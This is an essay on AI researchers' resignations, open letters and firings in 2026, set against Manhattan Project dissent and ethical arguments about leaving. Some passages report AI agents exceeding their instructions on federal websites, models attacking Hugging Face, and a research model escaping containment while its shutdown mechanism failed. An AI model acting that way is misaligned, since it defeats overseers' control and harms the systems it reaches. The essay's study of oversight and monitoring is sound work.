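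People who leave a frontier AI company also lose things that are harder to put a price on, such as its computing power, its inside information and the company of colleagues who share their worries. One of the former employees compared leaving to giving up a nationality. A researcher asked Kokotajlo who would protect him now. Coxon said that staying was one way of coping with feeling powerless, because an employee can at least watch the next model being trained. Nobody gave Rotblat a reason for staying quite like this. Bethe had hoped to have some influence at Los Alamos, whereas Coxon was describing the comfort of being close to events.

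The law restricts AI researchers much less than it restricted Rotblat, who faced the threat of arrest. They can resign and say why. But they must still keep company secrets, which may be one reason people like Coxon write about the industry in general terms and critics complain that they have revealed nothing.

Which jobs a departing researcher can take depends on what they object to. In 2024 a researcher who thought OpenAI was careless could move to Anthropic, as Leike and Wu both did, and continue the same work at a company that claimed to take the danger more seriously. Coxon had already made that move. Someone who objects to the race itself has to find work outside the frontier companies, where there are fewer jobs and much less access to the models.

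## Letters, warnings and dismissals inside AI companies

Like many other employees of AI companies, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks warned about AI while keeping their jobs at Anthropic. Six weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Other researchers argued with their executives about politics, regulation and military contracts, with some success. Then OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with outside experts. The reasons for the firings are still in dispute.

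### The right to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo's complaint about exit agreements in June 2024 was part of a wider appeal. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", and its text appears in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. The signers argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about broke no law. They wanted companies to promise four things:

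- not to forbid or punish criticism about risks
- to give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by members of its board, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both were inside the company, so neither gave staff a route to independent experts. Platformer complained that the signers had called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The signers could fairly answer that they were protesting against confidentiality agreements, but readers still had little evidence for judging the accusation.

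### What the July signers asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, the much larger appeal of 28 July 2026, is only a few sentences long. The signers wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said society might need to buy time, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet had the means to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support "an international effort" to build the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

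The signers asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. Some news reports missed the difference, including the CNN story that ran as ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more accurately described a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The signers did not ask any company to stop training a model, and they set no deadline. They did not say how dangerous AI would have to become before anyone used the tools, or who would decide. They also did not threaten to do anything if the government refused.

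The letter had 1,134 signers at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 when Willison (2026) blogged about it on 2 August. Most of the best-known signers worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and others came from smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. The signers included 394 people from OpenAI.

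Many of the signers were very senior, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer also signed, as did Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic. The letter is therefore better read as evidence that people at every level of these companies believed they might need to slow down and could not do so alone, not as a staff revolt against management.

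Some signers wanted more than the statement asked for. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared AI that improves AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that people had to coordinate to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, thought US support was vital to "the liberties of the free world". The signers of Szilard's petition also disagreed about what should happen next.

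The July signers accepted one premise of the race argument, that a company may hand the lead to someone else if it stops alone. Others in the industry see this as a reason to keep racing, but the signers concluded that governments should help everyone slow down together.

### How companies and the government answered

The companies' leaders mostly agreed with the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the day after the letter's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to defect whatever the other does. Here, each AI company is tempted to keep training while its rivals slow down.

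Executives could easily agree because the signers had addressed their request to the government. Altman made a more concrete promise on 12 September, when he said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that by late September the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown.

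President Trump was much less receptive. That month he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers and work together to keep the technology safe. This was a step towards the international effort the signers wanted, though nothing suggests that their letter caused it. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. The signers had not asked him to slow down, but he has little reason to pay for the means of doing so if he thinks it would lose the country its lead.

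### Researchers' influence over company policy

In early October Curi described a small group of researchers with extraordinary influence over their employers. They have this influence because companies need specialists who can improve the best models, and few people can. In 2025 companies competed for the most sought-after specialists with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep such people.

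In her clearest example, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from opposing regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California.

OpenAI replied that internal debate was good, but that its policy ultimately followed from how quickly its technology was advancing. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash against AI, which is another possible cause. OpenAI had an interest in denying that its staff could pressure it into decisions, just as the employees had an interest in claiming credit. A source close to the Trump administration, who had no obvious reason to flatter the researchers, gave the employees'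 version some support by complaining that they had "neutered" OpenAI. However, a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter on a narrower issue. The letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take Anthropic's place, so the signatories were asking their own employers to turn down business.

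By late November some employees' concerns had shifted from company policy to the models themselves. Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal did not make it safe. This was reasonable, since the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of a test.

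### Why OpenAI paused training

OpenAI paused some of its training twice that year. Condon dates the first pause to July, after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported it on 18 August. Fortune partly attributed the pause to the July letter. But a July pause would have begun before the letter came out or within three days afterward, so the letter is unlikely to have been the main cause. It may have had more effect on how long the pause lasted.

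The causes of the second pause are clearer. On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. In one case, they had copied freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Within hours, the company said it had paused training of its latest models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked this pause to a separate failure on 20 September, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment and its shutdown mechanism did not work.

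OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. Lawmakers and outside experts had also been pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI had had a serious failure five days earlier and had several government agencies to notify, so it would have had ample reason to stop even if no employees had complained.

Private warnings from staff seem to have had little effect before the first attack. Months earlier, two employees told OpenAI's executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October, which relayed this account from The New York Times.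 If the account is accurate, the employees gave a specific warning to the right people in good time, and the company put its schedule first.

OpenAI later produced evidence that they had been right. In October, it said its new monitoring systems had flagged the Hugging Face attack more than 30 hours in advance when it replayed the attack. Engineers who build a monitor after an attack know what to look for, so the replay probably overstates how well the same systems would have worked at the time. Still, better monitoring was clearly possible. Employees who wanted a pause had a much stronger case once they could point to an actual break-out, which is probably how staff pressure contributed.

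### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On Thursday 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. As part of that investigation, OpenAI had let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records for six days.

OpenAI said that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust. The firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," the company said in a statement quoted in Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The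 company did not say what information they had mishandled.

The researchers gave their side a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) and in posts on X:

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
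| Mikita Balesni | Alignment tests, and talks between companies on keeping models easy to monitor | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from what he sent |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |

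Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research. Both leakers and people who are merely careful about security use that setting, and it makes it harder for either side to prove what the messages contained.

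Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. The Information had reported, based on a separate leak, that OpenAI was working on designs that would be harder to monitor. The three denied being the source and said the article had damaged their own work, because Balesni was trying to get companies to agree on limits to such designs.

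The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because the researchers could have broken a written rule that nobody had been enforcing. They wrote that they had followed OpenAI's norms "as they then stood", and that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself. The two sides still dispute what the researchers shared, whether they had permission, and whether OpenAI would have fired less outspoken employees for the same conduct. Balesni called the firings "pretextual", but outsiders can't test that without knowing how OpenAI had treated similar cases. The House Democrats asked OpenAI whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted an answer by 13 November.

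Wang's case is the hardest to explain from either side. Her alleged offence had nothing to do with METR, so it does not fit well with the idea that OpenAI was punishing contact with outsiders. But opening one email by mistake and reporting it at once would be a weak reason to fire somebody, unless OpenAI knows more.

In their letter the three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed. An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Wang thought her former colleagues would conclude instead that "you could be next, without being told why". An unexplained dismissal can frighten people even if the company had good grounds for it, because they cannot avoid a mistake that nobody has described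 to them. Clear written rules on outside contacts would do more to reduce that fear than the memo did.

### What whistleblower law protects

In a post that Nolan quotes, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, explained that California law generally protects employees from being fired for reporting wrongdoing to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not if they go to the press or a private organisation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds protections for staff who handle the most serious risks at frontier developers. It too covers reports to the authorities and within the company.

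Based on what is publicly known, the three researchers therefore probably have no claim as whistleblowers. The law treats METR much as it treats a newspaper, even though OpenAI had invited METR in. An employee who took the same concerns to California's attorney general would have a better chance. The attorney general wanted to hear such concerns and had subpoenaed OpenAI that same week in an inquiry into security incidents.

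Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups. If it did, employees could hand trade secrets or details of security weaknesses to any organisation that claimed to work on safety. But the signers of the 2024 letter had a good argument for protecting such disclosures, since a regulator may lack the expertise to understand a warning about a new kind of model. A law could meet both concerns by protecting only disclosures to government-approved evaluators. The House Democrats more simply asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Koch (2026), who has helped AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show the danger of leaving such matters to the companies.

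### The AI letters and the Chicago protests

The Met Lab scientists protested too late, after officials had settled on using the bomb. The July signers in AI acted while the companies still believed that fully automated AI research was in the future. They had more time than the Met Lab scientists, though nobody knows how much, and AI development has no single event like the bombing of Hiroshima after which a protest would obviously be too late. But the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring found that acting early is not enough.

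The July signers' letter also reached the public at once, whereas secrecy kept the Franck Report out of print until 1946. Because the letter was public, no single official could suppress it as Groves had suppressed the petition. But the public mostly learned the signers' opinions. Much of the evidence behind those opinions is still confidential, and the October firings showed that researchers can lose their jobs for sharing it, or for appearing to.

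The difference in bargaining power is even larger. The Chicago scientists had finished their main task and had nothing to withhold. AI companies still depend on their researchers, and Brockman's cancelled donation suggests that executives know it. The July signers did not use this power, and it would have had limited effect on a government that does not employ them. It may also be temporary, because companies will need researchers less if AI takes over much of the research, as the signers expect.

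The Chicago scientists asked for definite steps, such as a demonstration or published surrender terms. The July request is much vaguer. A government could meet it by funding research on pacing AI, even if no company ever slowed down. This vagueness helps to explain why chief scientists and a chief executive could sign it alongside people who wanted to slow down immediately. Szilard had made a similar trade when he softened his petition to attract more signatures. The employees who opposed looser limits on military AI made more specific requests, and anyone could check whether their companies had complied.

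## Whether one scientist's departure changes anything

Geoffrey Hinton consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done his work, and Hans Bethe gave a similar reason for returning to work on the hydrogen bomb. Both were appealing to their replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do their work if they left. If it is high, resigning barely slows a dangerous project, and the person who resigns gives up any influence over it. Jacob Coxon challenged this reasoning when he asked other researchers whether they should carry on because AI was "happening anyway".

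The argument for staying rests on a prediction that the work will go ahead at much the same pace without one scientist, and a moral judgement that this makes it acceptable to keep doing it. The judgement could be wrong even if the prediction is right.

### How much one person slows a project

A hypothetical example shows why the prediction is often right. Suppose 1,000 people contribute equally to a project, and replacing anyone who leaves takes six months. The project then loses six person-months of work when one person leaves. It does 1,000 person-months of work a month, so it needs 6/1000 of a month, or roughly four hours, to make up the loss.

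If a tenth of the 1,000 staff leave together with three months of work remaining, and nobody replaces them, the other 900 have 3,000 person-months of work to do. That takes them 3.33 months, so the project finishes about ten days late.

A ten-day delay could have mattered, because it would have moved the first bomb from 6 August to 16 August, a week after the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan. But the calculation assumes that labour was the only constraint on the project. Los Alamos also had to wait for uranium and plutonium, so losing a hundred physicists might have caused no delay at all.

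The assumption that everyone contributes equally is even less realistic. These are the delays for the same imaginary project under different assumptions:

| What happens | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| One average contributor leaves | 4 hours |
| One leaves and nine others copy the decision | 2 days |
| One leaves, and everyone else works 1% less hard for six months | 2 days |
| Someone who does as much as 50 average contributors leaves | 9 days |
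| A tenth leave with three months to go, and nobody replaces them | 10 days |
| All the work has to wait for one person's successor | 6 months |

If a scientist's departure lowers morale even slightly, that can slow a project far more than the loss of the scientist. Feynman's calculating team at Los Alamos worked about nine times as fast once they knew what their work was for. The delays also add up if other scientists follow the first one out, but it takes a great many departures to delay a big project by even a week. The longest delays come from losing someone nobody else can replace, and few people are in that position.

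*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated August 2024), a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives two reasons to think that AI researchers are less replaceable than they suppose. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that companies are short of talent, in which case another researcher adds to the total work done instead of displacing someone else. Both points are reasonable, but they only somewhat lengthen the four-hour delay, so for most people any case for leaving has to rest mainly on something else.

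### Signal, influence and freedom

A departure can delay the work, send a signal to others, reduce the scientist's influence inside the organisation and free them to act outside it. These effects can work against each other, and their size depends on how the person leaves.

Because Rotblat had to hide his reasons and published them only in 1985, his departure sent no signal, even to Robert Wilson, who led his group. In *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle*, Greg Mitchell (2023) recalls that when Rotblat's essay reached him, he had never heard of its author, even though he was editing the antinuclear magazine *Nuclear Times*.

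Coxon's posts, by contrast, reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Few resignations reach so many people. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic seven months earlier drew about one million views in two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the difference mainly to timing. Polls show that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, around when Sharma left, and by September the public was readier to listen.

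Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Any effect of the resignation on policy is harder to show. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development, and the inquiry that Senator Josh Hawley opened that week was about the attack on Hugging Face.

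A large audience is also poor evidence that a warning is correct. Lichtenberg cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Coxon gave up unvested shares, which is better evidence, but only of his sincerity.

Coxon's example may matter more to other researchers than to the public. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that his lack of detail might make it easier for others to speak, since they would not feel they had to prove anything. Evan Hubinger's reply agreeing with him drew another 41 million views, according to Newton. Hubinger got this attention while keeping his job, though far fewer people would have noticed his reply if Coxon had not resigned first.

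The clearest example of this loss of influence is OpenAI, which dissolved its superalignment team after several senior members resigned in 2024. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells employees of frontier companies that they have rare influence "that may disappear soon". That could be a reason to stay and use that influence, or to resign while people still care who resigns.

What people gain by leaving depends on what they do next. Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo founded a forecasting organisation and co-wrote *AI 2027*, an influential report on how AI might develop. Rotblat later helped found Pugwash. These are all successes, and nobody keeps a list of the people who left and had no effect.

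The results of even the most consequential exit so far are hard to judge. In 2021, seven people left OpenAI, partly because of disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy on which safeguards its models would need as they became more capable, which seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. But their departure also added another strong competitor to the AI race.

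### Hirschman on leaving and protest

The economist Albert Hirschman studied how people respond when a company, organisation or country gets worse. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970), he called leaving "exit" and speaking up to try to put things right "voice". Loyalty makes people more inclined to stay and speak up.

Exit can weaken voice because the people who leave are often those who would have complained most effectively. Hirschman's examples were public schools and Nigeria's railways, which did not improve when they lost dissatisfied customers. Voice was "fatally weakened" because the customers who cared most about quality had gone. Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's safety staff in 2024. A company with plenty of applicants can survive the loss of its critics and may be easier to run without them.

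Hirschman returned to the subject in a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1980), first published in 1974. He contrasted the detailed information that complaints provide with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". Rotblat's exit was worse than silent because it misled his colleagues, who heard only that he was worried about his wife.

Managers may learn nothing even from steady losses if unhappy customers merely switch between equally bad suppliers, because each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them. This fairly describes what happens when safety researchers move from one frontier company to another, at least if, as Coxon thinks, the problem is the race itself. People may also be less willing to fight when they can easily leave. Hirschman cites a study of rural Italy before the First World War, which found that workers were less militant and less likely to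 vote socialist in provinces with high emigration.

Leaving conspicuously can strengthen a protest. Hirschman thought the hippies, who made a spectacle of dropping out of society, were "closer to voice" than the pioneers who just moved west. By that standard, Coxon's resignation was voice as well as exit.

A threat to leave can be even more powerful. In late 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly being dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Altman returned and replaced the board, so the employees got what they wanted without resigning. The episode shows that AI researchers can have great power if enough of them act together, but they used it to restore an executive whom the company's own overseers had tried to remove.

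### George and the keener rival

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that refusing to take part might be right even if leaving would change nothing or make things slightly worse. His best-known example comes from *A critique of utilitarianism* (Williams, 1973), and an abridged version appears in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and the strain his wife's job puts on the family is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he opposes it. The older man answers that the laboratory will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival without such scruples who would probably pursue the research more zealously.

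Utilitarians judge an act by its effect on everyone's well-being, so they would say George should accept the job. His family would be better off, and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams objected to utilitarians regarding this answer as obviously right. He thought they had left out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", as opposed to what other people do, such as the weapons work the rival would do if he took the job.

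Williams connected this responsibility with integrity. He believed that people have their own projects and commitments, which they don't value merely as ways to increase the total good. Course notes from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* give the example of a father committed to looking after his own son, not just to the welfare of children in general. George's opposition to chemical warfare is this kind of commitment, and utilitarianism requires him to drop it whenever somebody else is willing to do something worse.

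Williams concluded that if George is right to refuse, the reason is not side effects such as his guilt or the example he would set, though a utilitarian might cite both. George might feel so guilty in the job that it cancels out the benefits. But if accepting is right by utilitarian standards, his guilt is irrational by those standards, and the theory should give it little or no weight. He might also set a bad example, but hardly anyone will hear of his decision, and other chemists have probably made up their minds already.

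Williams accepted that consequences can matter. In a companion case, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth himself. Williams allowed that Jim might be right to shoot, but denied that this was obvious.

The natural objection is that George protects his own conscience while other people suffer the consequences. Williams replied to a similar charge against Jim that calling someone squeamish adds no new reason, and only invites them to see their feelings as a utilitarian would. This answers the accusation of self-indulgence quite well, but it is a weaker answer to anyone whom the rival's weapons injure.

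George resembles Lise Meitner, who refused to work on the bomb, more than he resembles Coxon. Unlike George, Coxon could hope to set an example, because millions of people heard about his decision. Williams's argument also works best for someone who objects to the work itself. A researcher who wants AI to exist but thinks companies are building it too fast has a less clear-cut commitment to protect. In a simpler version of Williams's argument, 80,000 Hours says there is a strong common-sense case for not doing work you believe would be harmful overall, even if someone else will do it.

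### Whether worried people should join frontier companies

80,000 Hours recommends some safety research, security and policy jobs at frontier companies to people who fear an AI catastrophe, but advises against most other jobs there unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders. It thinks that building larger models trained on more data probably speeds up dangerous AI the most. Coxon's work was close to this. 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, so it is not entirely disinterested.

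The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the objections in more detail when he moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help define the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he put the chance that the kind of AI Anthropic is building would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose that risk, and that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it anyway. He still thought joining might be the best way he could help.

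The Effective Altruism Forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues against joining an AI company. It says that no company has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much.

The main arguments and the best replies to them are as follows:

| Argument | Best reply |
|---|---|
| **For joining** | |
| Safety researchers do better work with the newest models and more computing power. | The company may forbid them to take their findings elsewhere. |
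| A careful company can set standards that its rivals copy. | Commercial pressure makes all the companies behave more alike. |
| Conscientious employees can improve a company's culture. | The culture may change the employees first. |
| **Against joining** | |
| The company makes a catastrophe more likely. | One person's work there can still reduce the risk. |
| Outsiders are better placed to restrain AI development. | A pause only buys time for safety research, which somebody has to do. |
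| Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on safety. | Some jobs, such as shaping Claude, exist only there. |
| Employees cannot speak freely. | They can agree terms in advance, as Carlsmith did, and leave if the terms fail. |
| Shares in the company bias their judgement. | They can arrange their finances so that they could afford to lose the shares. |
| Joining looks like an endorsement. | They can say publicly what they do not endorse. |

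The reply about shares is probably the weakest. A commenter on Carlsmith's post argued that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if it is found unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that friends, status and a secure job biased him much more than his shares did. Another commenter pointed out that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Carlsmith acknowledged the conflict of interest but decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and his family.

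If one scientist is easy to replace, both the case for leaving and the case for staying are weaker. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more person working on AI capabilities would increase the total by only 1/6,000. But if one person can do so little harm, it is unclear how the same person could do much good. The adviser answered that someone who learned from such work might go on to lead a new area of safety research. That is possible in a small field, but it would be true of only a few people, and many more could use it as an excuse. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument for much the same reason.

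Carlsmith's general defence of Anthropic is also uncertain. He feels worse about the world when he imagines it without the company, but concedes that a fair comparison must include what its staff would do instead. He is wary of arguments that depend on Anthropic taking actions that would badly hurt its business.

He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, which would raise the question of replaceability for a whole company. Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself in an interview quoted under Carlsmith's post, said that if it was unclear whether a powerful AI was safe, his decision would depend on how others were likely to react. A company that stopped might persuade governments and rivals that the danger was real, or they might laugh at it and continue.

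## Where the comparison between the bomb and AI holds and where it fails

The physicists and the AI companies both defended dangerous work by pointing to a rival who might finish first. Germany had given up on building a bomb by the summer of 1942, but the physicists did not know that. AI companies know their rivals are still at work because the rivals keep selling new models. So the race argument rests on better evidence in AI than it did at Los Alamos. But it has other weaknesses, and several features of AI development have no close counterpart in the Manhattan Project.

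### Mistaken races

In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield (2022) warned AI researchers that brilliant, well-meaning people had twice rushed to build weapons because they misjudged an enemy. One of his cases is Leo Szilard, who feared a German atomic bomb. The other is Daniel Ellsberg, later famous for leaking government secrets about the Vietnam War. In the late 1950s he was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military, and believed the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles.

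Ellsberg had good reason to believe it. The Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers in a surprise attack. In 1961 a new secret estimate put the number at four, while the United States had about forty. By then the Americans had rushed to build their own missiles, perhaps five years earlier than they otherwise would have.

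Belfield thinks the fear of Germany brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade. He suggests that governments might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it if it had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, thinks that without that fear the bomb would have come only several years later, and that several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. Barak's version seems more likely, since several governments were already studying fission by 1940. Even a delay of a few years, though, would have kept the bomb out of the war.

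Belfield worried about an "AGI gap". AI researchers might come to believe that an opponent, most likely China, had a real chance of building artificial general intelligence first, and then support a crash programme to beat it. He put the cost at about $84 billion a year, the same share of the American economy that the Manhattan Project took in its peak year. He advised researchers to check that a rival really was racing, to be wary of demands for secrecy, and not to give up their power as experts too easily.

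Readers raised two good objections to Belfield's argument. One said that he was judging the physicists with hindsight, and that building the bomb was the right decision given the uncertainty. Belfield largely agreed. Another pointed out that he had relied on two cases that fitted his argument and passed quickly over cases where people underestimated a rival. For example, American officials had expected the Soviets to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took them four years after the war. Belfield answered that he was telling a cautionary tale, not claiming that most races are imaginary. He and Christian Ruhl also wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) that not all "sprints" for new military technologies are mistaken.

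### Rivals who really exist

Belfield's first piece of advice is easy to follow in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell competing models, and Chinese companies release strong models too. A company can test a rival's model on the day it comes out. Oppenheimer had to judge Germany's progress from a journal paper that might have been a bluff.

But a released model shows only what a rival could do some months earlier. Outsiders cannot tell from it what the rival is training now, how careful it is being or whether it would slow down if others did. Belfield suggested watching where companies and governments use computing power, how much governments spend and whether leading researchers stop publishing. Barak writes that in the 1940s physicists in Germany, Russia and Japan noticed that their American colleagues had stopped publishing and concluded that the United States had a large fission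 project.

AI companies are therefore unlikely to repeat the mistake about whether a rival exists, but they could easily exaggerate how reckless their rivals are. Jeff Wu said Anthropic needed to believe its competitors were worse. Each company has an interest in believing this and keeps much of the evidence about itself confidential.

The physicists feared a German bomb, which would have endangered the Allies only if it worked. But if AI can escape its makers' control, a rival's failed project could be as dangerous as a successful one, and so could an AI company's own failed project. Finishing first then helps only if the winner is more careful than the loser would have been, and racing leaves less time to be careful.

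AI companies can at least negotiate with their rivals. Employees of competing companies signed the July letter together, and Sam Altman said the industry had to put egos and competition aside (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). No physicist working for Germany could have signed the Franck Report. OpenAI and Anthropic also answer to the same government, which could order both to slow down.

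The race argument is more persuasive between countries than between American companies, because Chinese companies are harder to bring into an agreement. But President Trump refused to slow down on the grounds that the United States was far ahead. If he is right about the lead, the country has time for some delay, so the lead is a reason to slow down.

### What would play the part of Germany's defeat

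Germany's surrender removed the original reason for the bomb on a known date, though almost nobody at Los Alamos acted on it. An AI company could likewise lose its reason to race if its rivals accepted the same limits it did, or if they fell so far behind that it could pause without losing its lead. A company that relies on the race argument could say in advance which of these events would make it stop.

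Anthropic did once promise to stop under certain conditions, but these concerned danger rather than rivals. In 2023 it promised to pause development if its models were about to reach a new level of capability and it could not put adequate protections in place, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It replaced that promise in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

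Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this has not yet happened. It now separates the measures it will take whatever its rivals do from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. It aims to follow the stricter ones when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

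That is a real condition about rivals, but meeting it would commit Anthropic to better safeguards rather than to stopping. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI came closer to naming an event that would make it stop. It promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and was close to building artificial general intelligence first, with the details to be settled case by case. This is nearly the reverse of the physicists' situation, in which a bad rival had already lost.

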